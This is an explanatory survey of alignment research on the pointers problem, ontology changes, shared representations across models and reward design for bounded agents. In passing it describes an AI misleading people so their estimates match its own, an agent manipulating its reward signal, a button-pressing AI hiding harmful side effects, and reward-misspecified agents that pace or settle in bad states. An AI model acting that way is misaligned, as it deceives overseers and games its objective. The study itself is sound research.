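Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. Suppose one world contains a hidden massacre, which appears in one picture in a thousand, and another contains a massacre that the newspapers cover, which appears in one picture in twenty. If the AI shows twenty pictures of each world, the person has a 2% chance of seeing the first massacre and a 64% chance of seeing the second. The AI would learn that people mind publicity about massacres much more than the massacres themselves, because it has fitted the person's estimates instead of their values. Wentworth points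 out that this diagnosis assumes the person's utility, u, has a real value that the estimate can differ from, and whether it does is what needs explaining.

He worries that the variables in u may not carry over to the AI or to the physical world, which can happen in three ways.

A variable in a person's model of the world may correspond to nothing real. For example, someone may want ghosts to actually be happy, but there may be no ghosts. The model may also leave out things that are real. A premodern thinker's model might not include genetic engineering, so they could not rank an AI's plans that involved it.

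The person may never have computed the variable. Suppose u is a sum with one term for each person's happiness:

u = f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + …

When a choice affects only X₃, a person can compare f(X₃) under each option and ignore the rest of the sum. Wentworth thinks people work this way, filling in their models only where a decision requires it. They can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever having thought of that stranger, but then an AI can't learn from their choices how much they value it.

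Finally, the data may not determine the variable's value. What looks like a smile may be a grimace. Wentworth also imagines paying someone to engrave our names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. We would care whether the names were there, but if someone had removed the plaque at the last minute, we might never know.

A reply in the comments shows why behaviour is such a weak guide to objectives of this kind. For any utility u over latent variables, one can average over what the agent does not know and get a utility over observations and actions alone:

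u′(o, a) = E[u(Λ) | o, a]

An agent that maximises u′ makes the same choices as one that maximises u until the model changes. The water robot's shelf-based reward for clear liquid, for example, matched a reward for water only until somebody restocked the shelves.

The AI must therefore use either the person's model, where u is well defined but predictions may be poor, or its own better model, where the inputs to u may not exist.

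### Helping someone whose concepts one doesn't share

Abram Demski, from whose posts Wentworth took the problem's name, distinguishes the mismatch between models from related problems, such as people's inability to think through everything they value. His example is depression, with five symptoms that are each present or absent. A model that allows any pattern of dependence among the symptoms needs 2⁵ − 1 = 31 numbers. A model with one latent variable, "depressed", needs only 11: the probability of depression, and the probability of each symptom with and without it. People use something like the second model. But many psychologists think that the symptoms reinforce one another and have no common cause, so a more accurate AI might use the first model, which has no variable for depression.

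Suppose people want to get rid of depression, and an AI with a more detailed model of the world than theirs is meant to help. It could convince them that depression had gone, but then the goal would be met only in their estimates. It could adopt their cruder model, but then it would be worse at treating the symptoms. Wentworth proposes looking for a translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that an AI should not simply settle for the best one available.

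He proposes judging the AI from the person's point of view. A patient can believe that a distinguished psychiatrist is better at telling who is depressed, even if the psychiatrist thinks about depression in terms the patient can't follow. Similarly, people can ask whether an AI's estimate of a variable in their own model is likely to track the variable's true value. The AI's estimate must be judged against the true value rather than people's own estimates, because an AI can make people's estimates match its own by misleading them. This proposal keeps the designer's goal in human terms while letting the AI think in different ones. It also means the standard for a good translation depends on human beliefs about what good evidence is.

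Demski thinks that the AI should start from human beliefs as well as human values. Kosoy, in a review posted below *The Pointers Problem*, agrees but asks how an AI with a person's values and prior beliefs could do better than that person. Kosoy answers that the AI can observe and do different things. For example, two reasoners might both assign a probability of 0.75 to a bottle holding water, but if only one has a chemical test, that one will choose better bottles. Kosoy treats access to a powerful computer as another such instrument.

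The review also sketches a formal solution. The person has a fixed, loose model with states S₀ and a reward r on those states. Each detailed hypothesis about the world has its own states S and an interpretation map ι that assigns each of them to a state in S₀. The reward of a detailed state s is then r(ι(s)). A learner can move between hypotheses as evidence comes in without losing its objective, because every hypothesis includes a map back to the loose model. However, the loose model can never change, and any hypothesis without such a map is excluded from the start.

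Several readers doubted that the problem is as hard as Wentworth suggests. One argued that an advanced AI will understand English very well, so we can identify the right variables by describing them in words. The reply was that an AI trained to get a button pressed may know exactly what its user means by "a fusion power generator" and still deliver a design whose side effects the user will notice only after pressing the button. The objector answered that this is a problem of motivation, whereas Wentworth's question was about finding the variables. The distinction seems fair, because if an AI already has the relevant concept, the designer and the AI can both understand the goal even though the AI has learned a different objective.

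Other readers thought that the ghosts posed no difficulty, because "if there are ghosts, I want them to be happy" makes sense whether or not there are any. Demski accepts this for someone who merely wishes ghosts well, but he then describes a person whose reasons for honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives all rest on pleasing the ghosts of ancestors. This person would react in some way to learning that there are no ghosts, but might not trust that reaction as a guide to what is right. Another reply is that few people are like this, because most of what moves someone to protect their family does not depend on believing in ghosts.

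A more radical objection is that people do not have a single set of true values. The commenter compares them to rational approximations of π: 22/7 is easier to remember, 355/113 is more precise, and neither is the true one. On this view, an AI could only model people in some reasonable way and satisfy the values in that model. The reply gives the example of a robot whose builder wrote a utility function into its code. One can describe the robot as circuits, software or atoms, and each description might suggest different goals, but "the utility function I wrote" still refers to one specific function. This works for the robot because someone wrote the function down. Nobody has done that for people, so the objection still largely applies to them.

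### When an agent replaces its own model

The same mismatch can arise within a single agent when its ontology changes. An ontology is the set of variables or states that a model uses to describe the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, which would leave its utility function without inputs.

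The designer could avoid this problem by defining utility on the agent's observations, which stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising the values it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

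He looks instead for a map φ from the new states to the old ones. If U is the old utility function, a new state s has utility U(φ(s)). If the map is uncertain, it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states.

To choose φ, de Blanc asks how well each model can stand in for the other. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix T gives the probabilities of moving from state to state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. With the subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, a good map makes these approximations close:

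T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ

A₁ ≈ A₀ φ

The first line, read from right to left, translates a state of the new model into the old model's terms, uses the old model to predict the action's effect, and translates the result back. The second line compares the sensor readings that the two models predict. De Blanc imposes the same conditions in the other direction. The return map φ⁻¹ need not be an exact inverse. The procedure adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

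His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, the computer search matched each new end with the corresponding old end, the new second square with the old second square, and the new fourth square with the old third square. It split the new middle square almost equally between the old second and third squares. The five squares then have utilities of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

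This case is easy because the agent can recognise the goal square by sight. If the goal were the old third square instead, the same map would give the new third square a utility of 0.496 and the new fourth square 1. This difference comes from fitting five squares into four, since nothing about the corridor itself makes the new third square about half as good as the fourth.

A smaller example shows that the choice of map can change what the robot should do. Suppose the water robot's old model has two states for a bottle, water (L), which is worth 1, and anything else (M), which is worth 0. Its new model has three states, fresh water (x), salt water (y) and solvent (z). x maps to L and z maps to M, but y could map to either. Suppose the robot must choose between a bottle of salt water and a lottery that gives it x or z with equal probability. The lottery is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The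 robot should therefore take the salt water if y maps to L, which makes it worth 1, and the lottery if y maps to M, which makes the salt water worth 0.

The problem remains even if the map is probabilistic. If φ sends y to L with probability p, salt water has expected utility p, and the robot's choice changes at p = 0.5. The old utility function does not determine p, because it was never defined for salt water. The new model's predictions don't determine p either, because they are the same for every value of p.

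De Blanc's procedure would give a value for p, but from a questionable source. Suppose the robot has a test strip that, according to the old model, turns blue for 90% of bottles in state L and 10% in state M. The map then predicts that salt water turns it blue with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. If salt water really turns it blue 90% of the time, the sensor readings alone favour p = 1. Another robot might have a strip with the same rates for L and M that turns blue for salt water only 10% of the time, which favours p = 0. The two robots would make opposite choices because of their test strips, even though they started with the same objective and now know the same chemistry.

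The designer's purpose could determine how to classify salt water. A laboratory that wants something to drink should count it as M, and one that wants something to put out fires should count it as L. The technician's tests protect the training reward from changes in the robot's model, because the technician's categories stay the same. But the technician also has to decide how to classify salt water, and the instruction "fetch water" may not cover that case. Designers who discover a new kind of case go through an ontology change of their own, independent of the agent.

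De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states and an agent whose sensors and motors never change, and it is too slow for large models. He also suggests giving the agent a single model, with the designer assigning utilities to some of the model's states and the agent generalising to the rest. This would turn the salt-water problem into one of generalisation, but someone would still have to specify which generalisation is right.

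### Do goals determine what an agent distinguishes?

In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that the model and the objective arise together, whereas the approaches described so far start with a model and define the objective using its variables. They illustrate how goals shape perception with a pedestrian on a busy road. A pedestrian who wants to cross needs to know where the crossing is and whether the signal is green, while one who wants a taxi needs to know which vehicles are taxis and whether they are free. The idea that goals shape perception comes from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group different objects together as "cups" because each can serve our purpose of drinking.

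Amir and colleagues call a sequence of observations and actions an experience. Since chance plays a part, a policy produces a probability distribution over experiences. A goal g is a preference ordering of such distributions. This is nearly Bowling and colleagues' definition, except that the preference here belongs to the agent and always concerns the agent's own observations. Two distributions P and Q are equivalent for the goal if each is at least as good as the other:

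P ~ Q if P ≽ Q and Q ≽ P

A telic state is a class of equivalent distributions. The goal's state representation is the set of all telic states.

Suppose a person planning to walk to a park can choose between six routes. If the goal is only to reach the park, the six routes are equivalent and make up one telic state. If the goal also includes picking up a coffee on the way, the same routes split into two telic states, because only some of them pass the café.

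The classes contain distributions over routes rather than individual routes. Suppose two of the six routes pass the café. A walker who picks a route at random passes it a third of the time. So does a walker who uses only two routes and takes the one with the café on a third of days. If only the probability of getting coffee matters, both habits belong to the same telic state.

Since no real agent can detect tiny differences in probability, Amir and colleagues let the agent ignore differences up to some threshold. However, this kind of equivalence does not divide habits into separate classes. With a threshold of 0.1, a habit that leads to coffee 30% of the time is equivalent to one that does so 38% of the time, which is equivalent to one that does so 46% of the time, but the first and last are not equivalent. A navigation example in the paper avoids this problem by using fixed cut-offs.

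A goal determines its telic states by definition, but different goals can share the same telic states. A walker who wants to pass the café and a walker who wants to avoid it divide the routes into the same two classes but rank them in opposite orders. Three classes can be strictly ranked in six ways. So even a complete list of the distinctions an agent draws would not reveal its goal.

The agent also needs some description of its experience before it can have a goal. The preference ranks sequences of observations and actions, so the agent must already have a set of possible observations and actions. A walker who cannot detect the café in any way has no experiences that differ with respect to it. Amir and colleagues accept that the agent's senses, its movements and the causal structure of the world constrain its telic states. Their theory takes the agent's model of the environment as given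 and does not explain how the agent learns it.

Telic states are also not enough to act on. For someone who only wants to reach the park, all six routes are equivalent, but they still have to know which street they are on to turn the right way. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their states discard information and may leave out some of what is needed to predict what comes next. An agent therefore needs variables that distinguish between situations that are equally good under its goal, and it can keep the same street map when it changes its mind about the coffee.

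In one part of the theory, the influence runs in both directions. In the navigation example, an agent takes 30 random steps along a line and should end up near position 2 and away from position −2. The agent can change its policy by only a limited amount in one update. When the target moves to 2.5, a single update can no longer reach it, so the algorithm inserts an intermediate state and returns a revised goal that includes that state. The limit on what the agent can do has then changed what it aims for, at least along the way.

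The thesis is convincing as an account of how goals influence which distinctions an agent draws. Amir and colleagues cite findings that maps of space in the hippocampus change with an animal's current goal. They predict that agents with telic states would learn long tasks with rare rewards faster than ordinary reward-trained agents, but they report no experiment that tests this. They also call their predictions about the brain speculative. The evidence they review supports a correlation between goals and representations. The stronger claim, that neither can exist without the other, holds only for representations defined as telic.

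### If different learners find the same variables

These difficulties would matter much less if different learners ended up with largely the same variables. A goal stated in human terms would then have a counterpart in the AI's model, and an agent that replaced its own model would find most of its old variables in the new one. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that something like this must happen among people. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the candidate meanings before they hear the word.

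The expectation that many kinds of mind will arrive at the same concepts is often called natural abstraction. Wentworth and Lorell ask when this is guaranteed for two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about observable quantities X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. Specifically, they ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever model Bob uses.

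Her variable has to be a natural latent, which means it meets two conditions. Mediation requires that X₁ and X₂ be independent given the variable, so that it explains everything they have in common. Redundancy requires that either X₁ or X₂ alone be enough to determine the variable's value. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two well-separated parts of the gas have the same temperature, so either part is enough to determine it, and given the temperature, the details of one part give no further information about the other.

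Suppose someone filled 50 bottles from one barrel, which held either water or solvent. A test strip on each bottle gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently of the others. Let X₁ be the readings from the 25 bottles on the left and X₂ the readings from the 25 on the right. Given the barrel's contents, X₁ and X₂ are independent. The majority reading on either side also identifies the contents, with a chance of error below one in a million. The barrel's contents are therefore very nearly a natural latent. Bob may think in terms of delivery dates or molecules, but if he predicts the same readings and can explain why the two sides agree, his latent variables must determine what the barrel held.

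Both conditions are necessary for the guarantee. Bob could use the left readings as his latent variable, because X₁ accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ share. Alice's variable would then be a function of his only if she could recover it from the left readings alone. The same applies to the right readings. With only one bottle on each side, a single reading would leave about 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the barrel, so the guarantee would be weak.

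This result answers part of the pointers problem by showing that certain variables must have counterparts in any model that meets the conditions. But it covers only variables that can be determined separately from several different parts of the data. The engraving on a distant spacecraft and the feeling behind a smile are hard cases because even all the data together may not determine them. Wentworth and Lorell also state that a natural latent does not always exist, even approximately. And knowing that Bob's variables determine Alice's is not enough to read Alice's variables out of a neural network.

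Experiments on trained networks address a looser version of the same idea. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design or one processes images and the other text. One test gives two networks the same 1,001 inputs and compares each input's ten nearest neighbours inside each network. Unrelated networks would share about 1% of these neighbours by chance. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the pattern of similarities among all the inputs.

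Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can score higher on such measures just because they are larger. They correct for this by comparing each score with those obtained after shuffling away any real correspondence between the two networks' inputs. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence on global measures disappeared. Networks, even those for different kinds of data, still matched in which inputs they represented as neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues propose a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

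The dispute continues. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that survived the correction differ from the others in both scale and what they compare, so the contrast is not simply between local and global structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which draws on dozens of pretrained vision and language models, suggests that the loss of global convergence may be an artefact. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, and correcting that maximum can by itself remove the trend. On this account, global convergence remains an open question.

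An objective defined in one model may not keep its meaning in another, even if the two models agree on which things are nearest neighbours. Suppose one model places fresh water, salt water and solvent at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 2.1. In both models, fresh water and salt water are each other's nearest neighbours, and the nearest neighbour of solvent is salt water. But the objective "fetch something within 2.5 of fresh water" excludes solvent in the first model and includes it in the second.

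More flexible comparisons have the opposite problem, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) explains. If any linear transformation counts as a translation, a small sample can make almost any two networks look equivalent. Suppose a network represents 100 inputs with linearly independent vectors, which is possible if it has at least 100 units. Some linear map then turns those vectors exactly into another network's representations, even if the other network's are random. A translated objective could score all 100 inputs correctly and fail on the next one. If translation instead has to preserve every distance, networks with different widths and training objectives will generally not count as equivalent, so the hypothesis has no definite truth value until someone specifies which transformations are allowed.

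There is also evidence that the parts of models' representations that converge are not the parts an objective would need. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and finds that their similarity is concentrated in the layers that process the input, before those that determine the answer. The similarity was greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from shared architecture. The paper concludes that learning pushes representations apart, but this is less secure because CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable without correction.

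Even strong convergence would leave it unclear what the shared variables represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) criticises the inference from similar representations to a single underlying reality, and raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a variable in the robot's model responds to both water and solvent, it could represent water and sometimes be wrong, or represent "water or solvent" and be right in both cases. A second robot with the same camera could have the same variable, so agreement between the two robots would not settle which it represents. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may have to consider what a system uses its representations for. This would bring back some of the dependence on goals that convergence was supposed to remove.

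Most of these experiments use networks that classify images or predict text, but an agent's objective has to rank the predicted results of its actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in world models, which make such predictions, as largely unexplored and sets out to study it. Besides neighbour overlap, it discusses model stitching, in which researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and check whether the combination still works. Researchers could test objectives in a similar way, by connecting one agent's objective to another agent's world model and checking whether it still ranks bottles of water above bottles of solvent.

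## Why the best reward depends on the agent that receives it

Russell and Subramanian's utility function scores every agent by the same standard, regardless of its internal workings. That standard is often not the best training reward for an agent with limited foresight, memory or time. Such an agent may do better by the designer's own measure if it receives a different reward, and the most helpful reward depends on the agent's limits.

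The designer's measure here is a formal statement of the designer's goal, and "reward" means the training reward. Most of the agents below either plan with the reward function or learn values directly from it, so their learned objective stays close to the training reward. (Goal misgeneralisation, where the two come apart, is a separate problem.)

### A corridor with food at one end

An agent stands at the closed end of a corridor, three steps from some food. Reaching the food gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, nothing else gives a reward, and the discount factor is 0.95. The designer wants the agent to eat soon. An agent that looks only one step ahead expects a reward of 0 from every move until it is next to the food, so it wanders at random until then. The designer adds a bonus of 0.2 for each step towards the food. The agent now prefers to step forward wherever it stands, so it walks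 straight to the food.

The same bonus ruins a far-sighted agent. For this agent, walking straight to the food is worth

0.2 + 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.95² × (0.2 + 1) ≈ 1.47

but stepping forward and back forever is worth

0.2 × (1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + …) = 0.2 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 2.05

So it paces and never eats. Without the bonus, it would have gone directly to the food.

An agent that looks only three steps ahead and replans after every step can still go wrong. When it is next to the food, eating at once is worth 1.2. Stepping back, stepping forward again and then eating is worth 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.95² × 1.2 ≈ 1.27, so it steps back. Each time it returns to that spot, it makes the same calculation and puts off eating again. An agent that looks only two steps ahead eats at once, because the three-step plan is too long for it to consider.

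### Choosing a reward for a particular agent

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice of reward into an optimisation problem. They had evolution in mind, with natural selection in the designer's role. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem out in full:

R* = arg max over R in 𝓡 of 𝔼[F(h)], where E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(R), E⟩

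𝓡 is the set of candidate rewards. A is the agent with its learning algorithm, memory, planning horizon and everything else fixed except its reward, and A(R) is that agent with reward R. E is an environment the agent might face, drawn from a distribution P. Running A(R) in E for its whole lifetime produces a history h, which includes all the agent's early mistakes. The designer's measure F gives each history a score, and 𝔼 is the average over environments and chance events. The optimal reward R* is the candidate with the highest average score.

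Two agents can have different optimal rewards for the same F, as in the corridor, because the formula includes the agent A even when F does not refer to it.

Usually one of the candidate rewards matches F. If F counts meals, for example, the matching reward is 1 for each meal and 0 otherwise. As long as 𝓡 includes this reward, the optimal reward scores at least as high.

For an unlimited agent, a reward that matches F is already optimal. Such an agent finds the behaviour with the highest expected total of whatever reward it receives, so if the reward matches F, no other reward could lead to behaviour that scores higher on F. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) lists as an established result that solving the optimal reward problem helps only limited agents.

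A bounded agent doesn't always find the best behaviour for the reward it is given. Each candidate reward leads it to some behaviour, often one that scores poorly on that same reward. The designer wants the candidate that leads to the behaviour with the highest F, and there is no general reason why that candidate should match F.

To count as unlimited, an agent also needs full knowledge of how the world works, not just computing power. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels on why evolution gave people desires for food and sex. The economists argue that a desire to maximise one's expected number of descendants would work better, but only in someone who fully understood the causal and statistical structure of the world.

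### Agents that run out of time

The 2009 experiments used a simple learner that keeps a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. In one, the agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating satisfied its hunger for one step, and F was the number of those steps. Drinking added nothing to F, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. After it drank, thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step.

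Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one also penalised thirst, but those that made relief from thirst too attractive kept the agent from eating often enough. With unlimited time, the agent could have learned from food rewards alone that drinking makes eating possible, but the thirst penalty helps it learn this sooner.

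Another experiment shows the value of an early start more clearly. Two boxes stood in corners of the grid. A closed box could hold food, which escaped unless the agent ate it in the step after opening the box. The agent lived for 20,000 steps, but there was no food for the first 10,000. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards gave a hungry agent −0.01 when one box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, which made opening boxes attractive even when they were empty. With this reward, the agent spent the first half of its life learning to run between the boxes and open them, so it was ready when the food arrived. An agent given the best reward based only on eating had to discover in the second half of its life that opening boxes leads to food. The boxes' locations varied between environments, so the reward could not encode the route, and each agent had to learn it.

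The best reward can change with the length of the agent's life alone. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) describes a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. A worm is easy to eat but counts 0.04 on the designer's measure. A fish counts 1, but the agent must carry a worm across the grid to catch it. For a lifetime of 25,000 steps, the best reward produced an agent that ate almost nothing but worms. For 26,000 steps, the best reward produced an agent that learned to fish, which took about 12,000 steps.

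### Limits on planning, perception and modelling

Other limits remain however long the agent lives. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) studied several of them in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, using a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. One corridor has a worm at its end, and when the agent eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer judges the agent by how many worms it eats per step.

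In the first version, the agent sees the whole grid and learns a correct model, but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. A worm can be up to eight steps away. If the worm is out of range, the designer's reward gives the agent nothing to choose by, and it moves at random. The alternative rewards included a bonus for actions that the agent had not recently taken in its current state:

1 − 1/c

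where c is the number of steps since it last took that action there. An action from one step ago earns 0 and an action from ten steps ago earns 0.9, so the agent searches systematically. This greatly improved agents with intermediate planning depths, and at some depths the better reward was worth at least two further steps of planning. It did nothing for an agent that planned eight steps ahead, because the designer's reward already made that agent behave optimally.

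Next, Sorg and colleagues removed the limit on planning but let the agent see the worm only when standing on it. The agent still treated its current observation as the full environment state, so its model predicted worms wherever it had found them before, even in a corridor it had just emptied. With the designer's reward, it ate fewer than one worm per 100,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate about 600. The best reward, which gave eating a weight of only 0.147 and recency a weight of 0.989, raised the agent's total to about 7,450, although its model was as wrong as before. An agent that kept a proper belief state ate about 11,530.

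In another version, two adjacent squares form a dark room, and the agent cannot tell which square it is in. Under its model, going in and coming out again will sometimes bring it out on the far side, so it keeps entering and leaving on the same side. The candidate rewards could include a running measure of the model's prediction error. The best reward penalised this error heavily and added a small bonus for actions the agent had rarely tried. With this reward, the agent took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step instead of 0.0138. The most it could have eaten without entering the room was 0.0903 worms per step.

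That reward is defined on the agent's internal representation, so computing it requires access to the agent's model. A designer who knew about the dark room could have produced the same detour with an ordinary penalty for entering it. But the penalty for model error also worked in a different grid, where a fan blew the agent away from the worm and the model failed for another reason. In that grid, the reward from the dark-room grid scored 0.0782, a reward tuned to the new grid scored 0.0806, and the designer's reward scored 0.0335. Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary illustration. Still, it suggests that defining a reward on the agent's own variables is useful because the agent's weakness may matter in places the designer has not foreseen.

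In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis prove a result in which the dependence on the agent's model is explicit. Let C(o, a) be the score that the agent ought to give action a after observation o, and let T be the model it plans with, which may be wrong. An agent that plans without limit will arrive at exactly these scores if its reward is

R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ × Σ T(o′ | o, a) × max C(o′, a′)

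where the sum runs over possible next observations o′ and the maximum over next actions a′. When the agent plans, it adds the future value that its model predicts, and the subtraction cancels this out. For example, let γ be 0.95 and let the right score for some action be 1. If the agent's model predicts a next observation where the best score is 1, the reward has to be 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. If another agent's model predicts one where the best score is 0, the reward has to be 1. The two agents need different rewards to behave identically.

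The formula is of little use to a designer who doesn't know the right scores, so Sorg and colleagues give an algorithm that adjusts the reward during the agent's life. They tested it on agents whose model left out the walls between the corridors. The agents eventually behaved optimally at every planning depth, but the bad model made their learning more than ten times slower.

Searching for a better reward also takes computing time that the agent could have spent on planning. Bratman and colleagues therefore distinguish weak mitigation, where a better reward exists, from strong mitigation, where searching for one helps more than spending the same time on planning. They split the agent into one part that chooses rewards and another that acts on them. They report that this agent outperformed a conventional one with the same computing time per decision in several small environments and the board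 game Othello. This supports the method for planners of this kind, but current AI systems work on far larger problems.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

There is a standard reply to the pacing example, which is that the designer chose the wrong kind of bonus. Researchers call the practice of adding bonuses to speed up learning reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some of its well-known failures to bonuses that lack a particular form. The safe form starts with a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

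γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential in the corridor is 0 three steps from the food, 0.2 two steps away, 0.4 one step away, and 0 once the agent has eaten. The first step forward earns 0.95 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.19. Stepping back again earns 0.95 × 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, which is −0.19 after discounting, so pacing back and forth earns nothing overall.

The same cancellation happens on every route. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its bonuses add up to

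[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

If the potentials are bounded, γ is below 1 and the potential is 0 when an episode ends, all the potentials after the first cancel, like the intermediate estimates in Gershman's sum of prediction errors. The total bonus then depends only on where the agent starts, so the bonuses change the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of change may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

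This rescues the far-sighted agent, but it doesn't make the bonus neutral for a bounded one. An agent that plans d steps ahead adds up only the first d bonuses, which leaves

γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀)

The first term depends on where the plan ends. The agent therefore chooses as if it had received the original reward plus an estimate of how good its final position is, and the quality of its choices depends on that estimate. The potential in the corridor is a good estimate, and even the one-step agent walks to the food:

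| Steps the agent looks ahead | Reward for food only | With 0.2 for each step forward | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wanders until next to the food | walks to the food | walks to the food |
| 2 | wanders until two steps away | walks to the food | walks to the food |
| 3 or more | walks to the food | paces forever | walks to the food |

A different potential is 1 at the closed end of the corridor and 0 everywhere else. At the closed end, walking into the wall and staying put earns 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, while stepping forward earns −1, so the one-step agent never leaves. An unlimited agent still goes to the food, because going there is worth −1 + 0.95² ≈ −0.10 and staying forever is worth −0.05 / 0.05 = −1. The guarantee therefore holds for this potential as well as the earlier one, even though only the earlier one helps the one-step agent.

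Programmers often add such estimates directly to the end of each plan, for instance in game-playing programs. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) show in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* that, in many agents, a suitable reward can reproduce the effect of any such estimate, but some rewards have effects that no such estimate can reproduce. Sorg concludes that even the best potential-based bonus is worse than the optimal reward for some agents and environments.

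The agent with the invisible worms already planned without limit, but in a wrong model. Potential-based bonuses cancel out in any model, so one defined on the states of that model would have left the agent's plans unchanged, and it would have stayed stuck. Singh and colleagues argue more generally that such an agent needs a reward that permanently changes what it does, which potential-based bonuses can't provide.

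Potential-based bonuses can still matter a great deal to a learner with a short life. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with such a bonus makes the same updates as one that has no bonus but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. If the potential is 1 in every state and the discount factor is 0.99, the bonus is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 at every step, which has the same effect as raising every initial Q-value by 1. Actions that the agent has not tried then look good, so it tries them. In the boxes experiment where food arrived late, the best reward based only on eating gave 0.5 for a meal and −0.01 otherwise, which is the same as 0.51 for a meal plus this bonus. A reward of 0.51 for a meal and 0 otherwise has the same optimal policies but gives the agent less reason to explore. Singh and colleagues suggest that rewards of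 this kind performed so badly because of this lack of exploration.

### When the reward treats means as ends

The thirst penalty and the bonus for walking towards food both attach reward to a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that this can have very bad results when an agent fully optimises its reward.

Their main example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state with a reward of −1, then a goal state with a large reward M, after which it returns to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely. If M is 100 and the agent takes 98 steps on average to leave the common state, a full cycle takes 100 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.99 per step, which is the best possible result.

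Suppose the designer's reward function mistakenly assigns 5 to the intermediate state, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Under this function, the full cycle earns 105 in 100 steps, or 1.05 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. So the agent stays there and receives a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues define the degree of mixing, β, by comparing the mistaken reward r̂ with the true reward r and the value V. V measures how much reward lies ahead from a state, relative to the long-run average. Apart from a change of scale or a constant,

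r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

In the 100-step example, a β of about 0.021 is enough to make the agent stay in the intermediate state. They prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, leads to the worst result if M is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. The theorem covers only this three-state example, but they expect the same problem in other environments where the agent can't return to the goal often and can easily remain in an unrewarding state that leads to it.

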